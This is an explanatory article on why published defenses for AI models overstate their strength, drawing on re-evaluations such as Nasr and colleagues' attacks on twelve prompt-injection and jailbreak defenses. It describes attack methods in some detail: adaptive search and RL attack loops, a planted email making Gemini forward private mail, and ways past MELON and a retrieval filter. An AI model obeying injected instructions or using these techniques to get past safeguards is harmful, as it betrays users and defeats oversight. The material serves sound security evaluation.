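# Why AI safety defenses look stronger in their authors' own tests

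## How a defense is tested and what overstatement means

A defense is a method meant to stop people from misusing or manipulating an AI system. Defenses range from adding a few sentences to a chatbot's standing instructions to retraining the whole model. The researchers who propose a defense usually publish the first measurement of how well it works, most often as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted harmful goals that an attack achieves against the defended system.

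These first measurements of attack success have often been too low. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses for language models. The reported attack success rate had been near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks exceeded 90% against most of them. The same problem has a longer history in image classifiers, where, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), authors tested defenses against fairly weak attackers and stronger attacks then broke them.

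### What the defenses are for

The oldest family of defenses deals with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a machine-learning system gets them wrong. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. More often the alteration is digital and too small for a person to notice. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them, the attacker needs an x′ that the classifier gets wrong while D(x, x′) is at most some small limit ε. One common defense is to train the classifier on altered images with their correct labels.

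Attacks on language models are harder to define precisely. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in data that the model reads, which divert it from the user's task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who regularly asks Google's Gemini to summarize unread email. An attacker who knows this sends a message containing instructions, and Gemini forwards the person's private email to the attacker. The hidden text can look harmless. A request to transfer fifty dollars, which an account holder might ordinarily type, is an attack when a stranger has planted it in a document.

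Unlearning and tamper-resistance matter most when the attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, as anyone can once a developer publishes them for download. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons. Tamper-resistance is the ability of a defense built into the weights to survive changes to those weights. An attacker may train the model a little more and see whether the missing knowledge comes back. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this attacker is strictly more powerful than one who can only change inputs. Testing is also harder, because the space of possible weight changes often has about a thousand times as many dimensions as the space of inputs.

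### The steps of an evaluation

Tests of all these defenses go through roughly the same stages, and the author makes a decision at each. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), from a Microsoft team, is a useful example because the team openly reports what it did. The paper proposes rewriting outside text so that a model can tell that text apart from its instructions. The team tried delimiting, which puts a marker at the beginning and end of the document; datamarking, which puts one between all the words; and encoding, which converts the document into a code that a capable model can still read.

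An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Access varies most. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Sometimes the outputs include the probabilities behind the model's words, which show the attacker how close a failed attempt came. Shi and colleagues call access to those probabilities gray-box, while Nasr and colleagues count it as a kind of black-box access.

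The Gemini team's threat model shows how much there is to specify. The attacker wants the model to make a particular function call that sends out private data. The attacker can plant text where the model will retrieve it but cannot change the user's request. The attacker also does not know the private data in advance, so the planted text has to work whatever the data is.

Security research, by contrast, has a firm convention about what the attacker knows of the defense. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, defenders assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and they keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. Hines and colleagues follow this principle by assuming that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) has leaked in full. They therefore advise against their own delimiting variant, because an attacker who knows the markers can imitate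 them.

The author then chooses attacks, which can be static or adaptive. A static test set is a fixed collection of attack inputs written without reference to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fixed, by someone who knows how it works. Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with some variation on a simple, generic instruction to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. These documents don't match their threat model, which assumes the attacker has read the system prompt. They discuss what such an attacker might try, but their results don't include one.

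The choice of attacks can greatly change a defense's test results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed injection templates with adaptive attacks, which revise themselves after observing the defended system's responses. On one small model, the highest attack success rate (ASR), averaged across defenses, rose from 21.7% with fixed templates to 41.8% with adaptive attacks; on another, the increase was 11.5 points. The paper promotes its own defense, which looks better if other defenses look weak, but adaptive attacks do usually succeed more often than fixed ones.

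*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a selection of existing benchmark attacks, and none succeeded against any configuration, because the underlying model was recent enough to resist them by itself. Newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against that model with no defense. A defense that did nothing could therefore have received a perfect score if it was tested only on the older attacks.

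Testers have to decide when to stop attacking a defense. The limit they set, called the attack budget, covers queries, optimization steps, training steps, repetitions and human hours, and a success rate means little unless the budget is reported with it. *PISmith* (2026) tested several attacks on a filter called PIGuard, with the same model behind it each time. A standard combination of known tricks succeeded 22% of the time. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for successful injections, reached 82% with one attempt per case and 92% with ten. Shi and colleagues address the problem by reporting the success rate of the best injection they found together with the number of queries it took to find it.

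After that, a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides which attempts succeeded. The keyword in the spotlighting test makes this easy, since a response that contains only the keyword is plainly a success for the attacker. The result is more ambiguous when the model writes a proper summary and adds that the document seems to contain an instruction about printing a certain word. Hines and colleagues count that as a failed attack. They also describe a looser measure that counts any sign of influence, which gives higher attack success rates, and they say the defenses show the same trends under both measures.

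Jailbreaks are harder to score because people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and researchers now commonly use a language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defense uses the same judge internally, blocks every answer it flags as harmful, and so gets a perfect score by construction.

The last step is the report, which should show how much the defense harms ordinary use as well as the ASR, because a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. Reports on prompt injection defenses now usually measure this harm through utility, which *PIArena* (2026) defines as performance on the user's own task. Two defenses in *The Devil is in the Context* had the same ASR of 7.5%, but utilities of 40% and 90%. The percentages in that experiment all move in steps of 2.5 points, which would fit a set of about forty cases, so small differences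 mean little, but this one is large. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) attributes some of the lost utility to defenses that react to superficial features, such as the position of a sentence or the presence of certain words, and so reject harmless text.

The spotlighting paper's abstract condenses its results into a sentence that omits limits reported in the body. It gives a fall in attack success rate (ASR) from above 50% to below 2%, with minimal impact on ordinary tasks. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the three models in the study, no single variant of the defense achieved both results. Datamarking did no harm on four standard language benchmarks but left an ASR of 3.1% when the model summarized documents and 8.0% when it answered questions about them. Encoding lowered those rates to 0.0% and 1.8% but badly damaged the model's ordinary performance, so the paper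 recommends it only for stronger models.

Adding worked examples of attacks to the prompt cut the attack success rate below 5%, but the authors declined to rely on that figure because both their examples and their test documents reflected attacks people already knew about.

Companies that test a finished product follow a longer version of this sequence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to write down in advance what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. It also asks them to have third parties gather or check the evidence, and to repeat the assessment after release as new jailbreaks appear.

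### What counts as overstatement

The author-reported result is the effectiveness figure in the paper or document that introduces a defense. Overstatement is the amount by which that figure exceeds the defense's real strength within its stated threat model.

A defense's real strength is how well it withstands the best attack its threat model permits, because a determined attacker will use whichever attack works. Let S\* be the share of harmful goals that the best permitted attacker would achieve, and S the ASR that the author reports. The overstatement is S\* − S, in percentage points. If the author reports 2% and the best permitted attacker would achieve 60%, the overstatement is 58 points.

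The meaning of "best" depends on the threat model. If the attacker can use a different method on each target, a goal counts as achieved when any permitted attack achieves it, so S\* can be higher than the success rate of any single attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way. The Gemini attacker has to commit to one planted text without knowing the secret, so S\* in that case is the success rate of the best single text.

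Researchers usually can't calculate S\*, because they would have to search every permitted attack. They have to estimate it with the best rate from an independent re-evaluation, which is a later test by people who did not create the defense. Those people can also miss attacks, so the gap they find is more likely to be too small than too large.

The subtraction also makes sense only if both numbers describe the same defense under the same conditions. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks with tools such as email. The benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and an adaptive attack more than 95%. The 95% isn't directly comparable to the "below 2%" in the original paper by Hines and colleagues, because the tasks and apparently the defense were different. The original tasks were summaries and questions about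 documents, and Nasr and colleagues describe special delimiter tokens around a block of text, which fits the delimiting variant that Hines and colleagues had advised against. The result is strong evidence that the static attacks made the version under test look stronger than it was, but weaker evidence of how far the original paper overstated the strength of datamarking or encoding.

A defense that fails outside the threat model its author claimed has not been overstated. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an image defense that is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain overall size. An attack that beats it under a different limit, such as one on the largest change to any single pixel, reveals something useful about the defense but "is not a break of the defense", because the claim did not cover such changes.

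An author can make a claim true but nearly worthless by assuming an attacker who has never heard of the defense. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker. Language models add another difficulty, because researchers nearly always let the attacker type anything and have not agreed on what separates a real attack from a trivial one. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful output without exposing a new weakness. When a paper doesn't state its limits, readers have to infer them from its claims, and any estimate of overstatement is only as reliable as that inference.

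A defense that makes an attack harder without stopping it is also not overstated, provided its author claimed only that. Shi and colleagues think this is mostly what defenses can offer at present, since formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. Suppose an author claims that an attacker with 100 queries will succeed 5% of the time, and a later tester succeeds 90% of the time with 100,000 queries. Both can be right, because the claim fails only if someone succeeds well over 5% of the time with at most 100 queries.

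Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing resources to find out whether each defense worked, not how hard it was to break. They acknowledge that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a paper that reports an attack success rate near zero without stating the attacker's computing budget implies that its defense also works against attackers with large resources, so it is fair to test the defense against them.

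## Why failed attacks cannot show that a defense is strong

One successful attack proves that a defense can fail, but a failed attack proves much less, because a different attack might have worked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defense, while its author has to show that there is none. Seven of the nine image defenses they studied disabled the standard attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

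The asymmetry exists throughout computer security. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) points out that people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. A system that has run for years without a break-in may still have a hole that nobody has found.

### The one-sided bound

Suppose a tester has n harmful goals. Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, and T the set of attacks that the tester actually tried. Let s(a, g) equal 1 if attack a achieves goal g against the defended system, and 0 if it doesn't. If the attacker can choose a different attack for each goal, the real vulnerability S\* and the measured vulnerability S are

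S\* = (1/n) · Σ max s(a, g), with the maximum over every a in A

S = (1/n) · Σ max s(a, g), with the maximum over every a in T

where Σ adds up the results for all n goals. Every attack in T is also in A, so for each goal the maximum over T is at most the maximum over A. S therefore can't exceed S\*, and the overstatement S\* − S is never negative. Adding another attack to T can raise S or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it.

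Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe the same relation for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk a model's "obscurity" to a particular attack. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. They tested PixelDefend, a defense that tries to clean an altered image before classifying it. Its accuracy was 75% in the original evaluation but less than 10% under their own attack, a gap of more than 65 points. The true gap could be larger, because their attack might not have been the best one either.

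Ordinary accuracy tests don't have this problem. If a researcher measures accuracy on a random sample of photographs, a larger sample will usually bring the estimate closer to the truth. But a larger sample won't show whether an attack that nobody tried would work. Random inputs are a poor substitute for a deliberate search. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker who knows which inputs cause failures needs only one trial.

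The bound depends on correct scoring. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how a judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate when each goal gets one attempt. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognizes a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, the measured rate will average TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). When the true rate is 50%, a judge that recognizes 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures produces an average measured rate of 60%, so the bound no longer holds. A judge that never miscounts a failure but recognizes only 60% of successes produces an average of 30%.

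The bound also doesn't account for sampling error. If a model's answers vary from run to run, an attack can by luck do better in a short test than it would in a long one, so the measured rate can be higher than the true rate.

### What a clean result does show

Failed attacks still provide some evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research lab of the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) disputes the view that clean safety tests are close to worthless. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful output is below 0.57%. At any higher rate, 520 harmless outputs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. With 2,100 prompts, the limit falls to 0.14%.

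These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model misbehaves only on one kind of input, which almost never appears in the test but makes up almost everything users send. The test will probably find no misbehavior, even though the model misbehaves nearly every time someone uses it. Kaur uses this extreme case to argue that statistics alone can't show that a result from one set of inputs holds for another. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that the test left out.

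Even within the test, the number of prompts can overstate the evidence, because test writers often produce many versions of the same template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. By Kaur's formula, 520 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, provide about as much information as 274 unrelated prompts. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, they count as one attempt.

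A tester can make a failed attack more informative by running the same attack on a system that is known to be weak. Kaur calls this a positive control. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defense is very little evidence that the defense is strong. If the attack reliably breaks weak systems and rarely breaks strong ones, its failure against the defense is evidence of strength, and Kaur gives a way to calculate how much.

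### Combining attacks

The formula for S takes the best attack separately for each goal, but a paper may report only its best single attack. Suppose a tester runs three attacks on ten prompts. Attack A breaks prompts 1 to 3, attack B breaks prompts 3 to 5, and attack C breaks prompts 6 and 7. A and B each score 30% and C scores 20%, so the best single attack scores 30%. An attacker who can choose an attack for each prompt breaks prompts 1 to 7, which is 70%. Averaging the three scores gives 27%, which isn't the success rate of any of the three attacks or of an attacker who can choose among them.

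Athalye and colleagues advise authors to run many attacks and report the result of the best attack on each image. This means taking the classifier's lowest accuracy on each image across all the attacks, then averaging over the images. It is less informative to average the accuracy under each attack over all the images and then pick the attack with the lowest average.

The two methods don't always differ as much as they do in the example. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the strongest single attack on an image classifier often comes very close to the combined result. Even so, the combined result avoids comparisons in which one defense looks better against the first attack and worse against the second.

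Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot sees each reply and can switch to another attack, so the 70% figure applies even if they didn't know in advance which attack would work. The 30% figure applies to the Gemini attacker, who has to commit to one text.

Repeating the same attack also counts as combining attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. To test how much repetition alone could achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study. They collected fifty replies to each prompt, using a setting that makes replies highly random. Their judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the prompts. The earlier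 study had reported 31% with one reply per prompt.

These figures aren't perfectly comparable because the two studies used different judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that some of the prompts weren't really harmful. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 392 harmless replies 98% of the time. Still, if the threat model lets the attacker try fifty times, a test with one attempt per goal uses a weaker attacker than the defense is claimed to stop.

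### Revising a defense until the attacks fail

An author usually tests a defense against a set of attacks during development and keeps changing it until those attacks fail. The measured attack success rate can then be too low, even if every attack is competent and every score is correct.

Suppose an author tries twenty variants of a defense, all with a true ASR of 10%, and tests each on its own independent set of 100 prompts. In most of the tests, between seven and thirteen attacks will succeed. Any one variant has only about a 6% chance of allowing five or fewer. But the author publishes the variant with the lowest count, and the lowest of twenty such counts averages about five, so the published ASR is about half the true one. If the author retested that variant on 100 new prompts, the measured ASR would average 10%.

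Larger tests reduce the error. With 1,000 prompts for each variant, the lowest of the twenty results would average about 8%. In real projects the variants also differ in strength, so part of the best-scoring variant's advantage may be real.

New prompts correct for luck, but not for a defense that the author has fitted to a particular attack. When an attack stops working after several rounds of changes, the author may have fixed the weakness or may only have blocked that attack's way of reaching it. Testing with another thousand prompts built by the same attack won't show which happened. This is why Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defense only with the attack used to train it. Even if that attack was the strongest one known at the start, it probably isn't the strongest against a defense tuned to resist it.

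Machine-learning researchers typically address a similar problem by developing a model on one part of their data and holding back another part, the test data, until they have finished making choices about the model. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to this held-out data. Because the attack didn't exist during development, the author couldn't have fitted the defense to it.

If the author patches the defense after the final attack succeeds and reports that the attack now fails, the attack has become part of development, just as test data becomes development data once a researcher has used it to choose a model. The patched defense is a new defense, and it needs a new attack designed with knowledge of the patch.

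A final attack is still weaker evidence than a held-out data set. A randomly sampled held-out set gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy on similar data. A final attack removes the advantage the author gained by selecting among variants, but the attacker may have missed a way to break the defense, so the attack's success rate is only a lower bound on the real vulnerability.

### Certified defenses

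Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that no permitted attack can succeed on certain inputs. This proof gives an upper limit on S\*, whereas attacks can only give a lower limit.

An image has too many possible alterations for anyone to check them all. Uesato and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to replace the attacker's problem with an easier one that a computer can solve exactly and that gives the attacker at least as much freedom. If this imaginary attacker can't change the classifier's answer, no real attacker limited to the allowed alterations can. But the proof may fail for an image that is actually safe, because the imaginary attacker can do things that a real one can't. Researchers who build certified defenses therefore train the classifier to keep the solutions to the two problems close together.

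Combining proofs with attacks gives a narrower range for the real vulnerability, S\*. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, a proof shows that 40 of them are safe from any permitted alteration, and attacks succeed on 35 others. Nobody knows whether the remaining 25 are vulnerable, so S\* lies between 35% and 60%. Without the proof, it could be from 35% to 100%.

According to Carlini and colleagues, the proof behind a "certified" defense generally shows only that no adversarial example exists within a distance ε of each example in a specific set. It proves nothing about other images, which are the ones a classifier will process in use. They contrast this with cryptography, where a proof applies to the algorithm itself rather than to a list of messages.

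The proof also doesn't cover alterations larger than ε. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that the images within a small distance of the original are generally only some of those an attacker could use. It gives an example in which the risk is zero within that distance but total across all the images an attacker could use. A proof up to ε therefore doesn't show that the classifier resists all inconspicuous changes.

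Certified guarantees have also been weak. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019, the best methods could certify some robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but only against small alterations. The best uncertified defenses often appeared orders of magnitude more robust, although those estimates came from attacks that had failed. A proof for a language model would also need an exact description of what the attacker may do, which is hard to write when the attacker can type anything.

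Proofs in other areas of security depend on assumptions too. Herley gives the example of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. Its proof of security assumes that a certain calculation is too hard to carry out. If that assumption is wrong, a successful attack will eventually reveal the mistake. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests more generally that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do.

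### Attackers who know the design and attackers who don't

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, A includes attacks that depend on knowledge of the design. An author who assumes the attacker lacks this knowledge excludes those attacks, which lowers S\*. The resulting claim holds only while the design stays secret, and publishing the defense reveals the design.

The principle allows a replaceable secret such as a key, but Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker shouldn't be able to work out the secret by querying the system. The defense can keep secret the random choices it makes anew for each input, provided the attacker knows how it makes them. A fixed random number added to every output fails this requirement because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

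Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy protected MELON, a defense against prompt injection. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden request for a summary. If the model takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the action as caused by planted text. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this design. With full knowledge, it succeeded 95% of the time by using text that took effect only in the first run. Secrecy therefore stopped some attacks, but an attacker with enough computing power could usually succeed without knowing the design.

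One objection is that many real attackers have little knowledge and few resources, so S\* describes someone most systems will never face. Herley offers some support for this, noting that what can happen often doesn't, and that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. He also points out that nobody can refute the claim that a precaution is necessary, because a disaster that hasn't happened yet still could, so security advice accumulates. Similarly, a successful laboratory attack proves that a defense can fail, but not that anyone outside the laboratory will bother to break it.

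The objection is a good reason to make narrower claims and state the attacker's limits in the threat model. But those limits have to describe a plausible attacker. Athalye and colleagues reject arbitrary caps on computation, such as a few thousand attack steps, because a defense isn't more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues distinguish codes that would take more computation to break than anyone can perform from defenses that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day.

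A lack of knowledge also limits attackers less reliably than a lack of money. Once a skilled attacker posts a jailbreak, people who couldn't have invented it can copy it, often at almost no cost. A test that includes only the attacks unskilled people know today will then be out of date.

An author could instead try to estimate how often real attackers succeed on average, rather than in the worst case, but that would require a representative sample of real attacks. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most of those queries came from ordinary users, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

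## Attacks not designed for the defense

Authors who don't adapt their attacks to their defense usually test it with either a static test set or an unmodified general attack algorithm that worked on other systems. Both methods leave out attacks that exploit the defense's own design, and later testers have often succeeded with such attacks.

### Static test sets

A static prompt injection benchmark supplies tasks, simulated tools and a fixed attack text placed in a tool's output, such as an email or a calendar entry. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), early papers on prompt injection attacks provided such benchmarks, and newer adaptive attacks still use their scenarios.

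Authors have good reasons to test a defense on a fixed set of attack texts. Everyone who runs the same texts gets comparable results, and the test takes few resources and no skill at attacking. It also follows normal practice in machine learning, where researchers compare models on shared test data. *RAISED* (2026), a proposal for training agents to resist injected instructions, assumes an attacker who chooses the text without reference to the defended model, and notes that this matches the protocol of three standard benchmarks.

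The attacks in a fixed list often share features that an attacker doesn't need, and a defense can block the whole list by reacting to one of those features. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports an example from a system that answers questions using documents it looks up. The attacker plants documents that lead the model to a chosen wrong answer, such as the Pacific instead of the North Atlantic. Against attack documents from earlier research, a three-layer defense cut the attacker's success rate from 79% to 1% over 100 questions, and the first layer accounted for all of the reduction.

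The documents in the first test opened with the question that the attacker expected a user to ask. A team that had stopped after that test could have published the 1% figure. When the attacker left out the question and kept the rest of the text, the first layer blocked none of 500 documents. Without that layer, the defense made no useful difference. Success rates with and without the defense were within six points of each other on one set of questions and within one point on another.

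### Attack algorithms reused unchanged

An attack algorithm looks like a harder test because it searches for a weakness in the actual system. The standard attack on an image classifier starts from the original image and calculates how small changes to the pixels would affect the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is. It then changes the pixels in a series of small steps that raise the loss. An author who runs this attack with full access to the defended classifier is using a method that broke many earlier defenses.

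However, the algorithm only optimizes the loss it is given, and a loss that works against an ordinary classifier can steer it in the wrong direction on a defended one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. One of them assigned each class a fixed point and labeled an image by the point nearest to the classifier's internal description of it. The original tests used standard attacks with the usual loss, and the classifier kept about 24% accuracy on a common set of small photographs. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced that loss with the distance to each point, which the classifier uses to choose a label, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

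Another defense compressed each image before classifying it. Its developers ran several attack algorithms on the classifier without the compression, then showed that compressing the altered images made them harmless. This amounts to a static test, since the attacks were complete before the defense was applied. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and the classifier together. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels per image, about the same as the 15 reported in earlier work for an undefended classifier.

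Some authors test their defense with an attack that someone else had adapted to a different defense. The borrowed attack fits the older design, even though the test can look adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues state the general problem as an informal theorem: for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it.

### Training and testing on the same attacks

Many defenses for language models are trained on attacks. A typical filter is a small language model trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known jailbreaks or injections. If its developers then test it on attacks from the same public sources, they mostly find out whether it learned those attacks.

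Testing on a held-back part of the collection doesn't solve this. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 injections in a collection use one of five phrasings. A filter that has learned only those five will catch about 90% of a held-back sample, but an attacker with a sixth phrasing will get past it every time. In most of machine learning, a model that handles only familiar cases is still useful because those cases keep turning up, whereas attackers stop sending what the filter blocks.

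A defense can be tested on new tasks and still face only attacks that weren't designed for it, as happened with MetaSecAlign. Its developers trained a version of Llama-3.3 70B to resist standard injection templates, using tasks that didn't involve tools. They then tested it on AgentDojo, where the model does use tools, and reported a 2% attack success rate. The result showed some ability to generalize, because the tasks were new to the model, but AgentDojo's attacks were also fixed templates. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the model with a search method that revised the attack text after each attempt, the success rate was 96%.

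*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* attributes such failures to training examples that cover too few attack strategies. Researchers had seen the same problem in image classifiers years earlier, when training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against new alterations. Generating new attacks on the current version of the classifier throughout training helped.

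The fresh attacks used in adversarial training also have to be strong. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied randomly discarded pixels and rebuilt the image. It was combined with adversarial training, but the training attack didn't properly account for the random choices. Under a better attack, the combination kept 32% accuracy, while the same kind of network kept over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the defense had made the training less effective.

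A filter can stop every attack in a static test and still have serious gaps. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections automatically, the filter PIGuard reduced the success rate of the static attack to 0.0% on every model tested. According to the paper, a low success rate for static attacks is easy to achieve.

### Twelve defenses attacked again

The largest test of this problem in language models is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues. Its twelve defenses fall into four groups:

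- Prompting defenses change the text around the model's input. They were Spotlighting, which marks outside text; Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after it; and RPO, which adds wording that its developers optimized to prevent jailbreaks.
- Training defenses change the model itself. They were Circuit Breakers, which is aimed at jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which are aimed at prompt injection.
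- Filters classify text as safe or unsafe. They were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. MELON compares the model's actions with those in a second, hidden run.

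All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, keeps the promising ones and uses the results to change how it produces the next batch. Nasr and colleagues carried out this loop in four ways.

Their gradient-based attack used the model's weights to calculate which substitutions of words or word fragments would make a forbidden answer more likely. This method works less well on text than on images, because text can only change in whole units. They used it only against RPO.

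In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model with no safety training wrote a candidate attack, received the response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. It ran 32 of these sessions per case, and the researchers updated its weights to favor attacks that scored well. They also gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense.

In the evolutionary search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, another graded the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied pool of the best texts. The grades let the search improve before its first success, which would not have been possible if it had recorded only success or failure. The search could make up to 800 queries per case, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

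People carried out the fourth kind of attack, in a competition.

The attacker's access varied with the method. The gradient attack needed the model's weights, and several of the reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities the model gave to particular words. Against filters, the search attack received the filter's verdict and confidence score. This access is generous, though it fits Kerckhoffs' principle.

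Nasr and colleagues ran both AgentDojo's standard static attack template and the search against the defenses they tested on that benchmark. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, with the static template before the arrow and the search after it. Each column is a different underlying model. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, so its result without any added defense is in the top row of the last column.

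| Added defense | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |
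| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 |

The 1% static attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues cite for Spotlighting comes from its use on MetaSecAlign, a model on which the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%, so even the static test gave little reason to trust it on that model.

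The GPT-5 Mini column has the same problem as the outdated benchmark attacks in *The Devil is in the Context*. The template attack never succeeded against that model, with or without a defense, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defense.

MELON and PIGuard looked best in the static test, where both cut the attack success rate on Gemini-2.5 Pro from 30% to 0%. Under a search-based attack, MELON failed 89% of the time. On Llama, it failed 95% of the time against an attacker who knew its design. PIGuard held up best, failing 71% of the time on Gemini, but it also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their modest resistance if they were tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

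The table also gives some evidence that the defenses help on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, and they expect a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. That is plausible given the table's other three columns, but they didn't run the larger attack.

They tested the remaining four defenses on other benchmarks. Their attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help, and in every case they tried against StruQ. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make a model do a different job from the one its user had assigned, such as detecting spam instead of judging whether a text was positive or negative. The redirected model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model, and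 the defense detected none of the attacks. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defense caught almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones.

### The human competition

Over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Each of the competition's 40 challenges had a task from AgentDojo, a goal for the attacker and a model with or without a defense. Participants typed text into a box, watched the model's reasoning and tool use, and tried again. Shorter successful texts earned more points, which encouraged people to keep working after their first success. Nobody told them which model they faced or whether it had a defense, so they adapted to what they saw without knowing the design, as a fully informed attacker would.

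Participants beat every challenge. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the automated search on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

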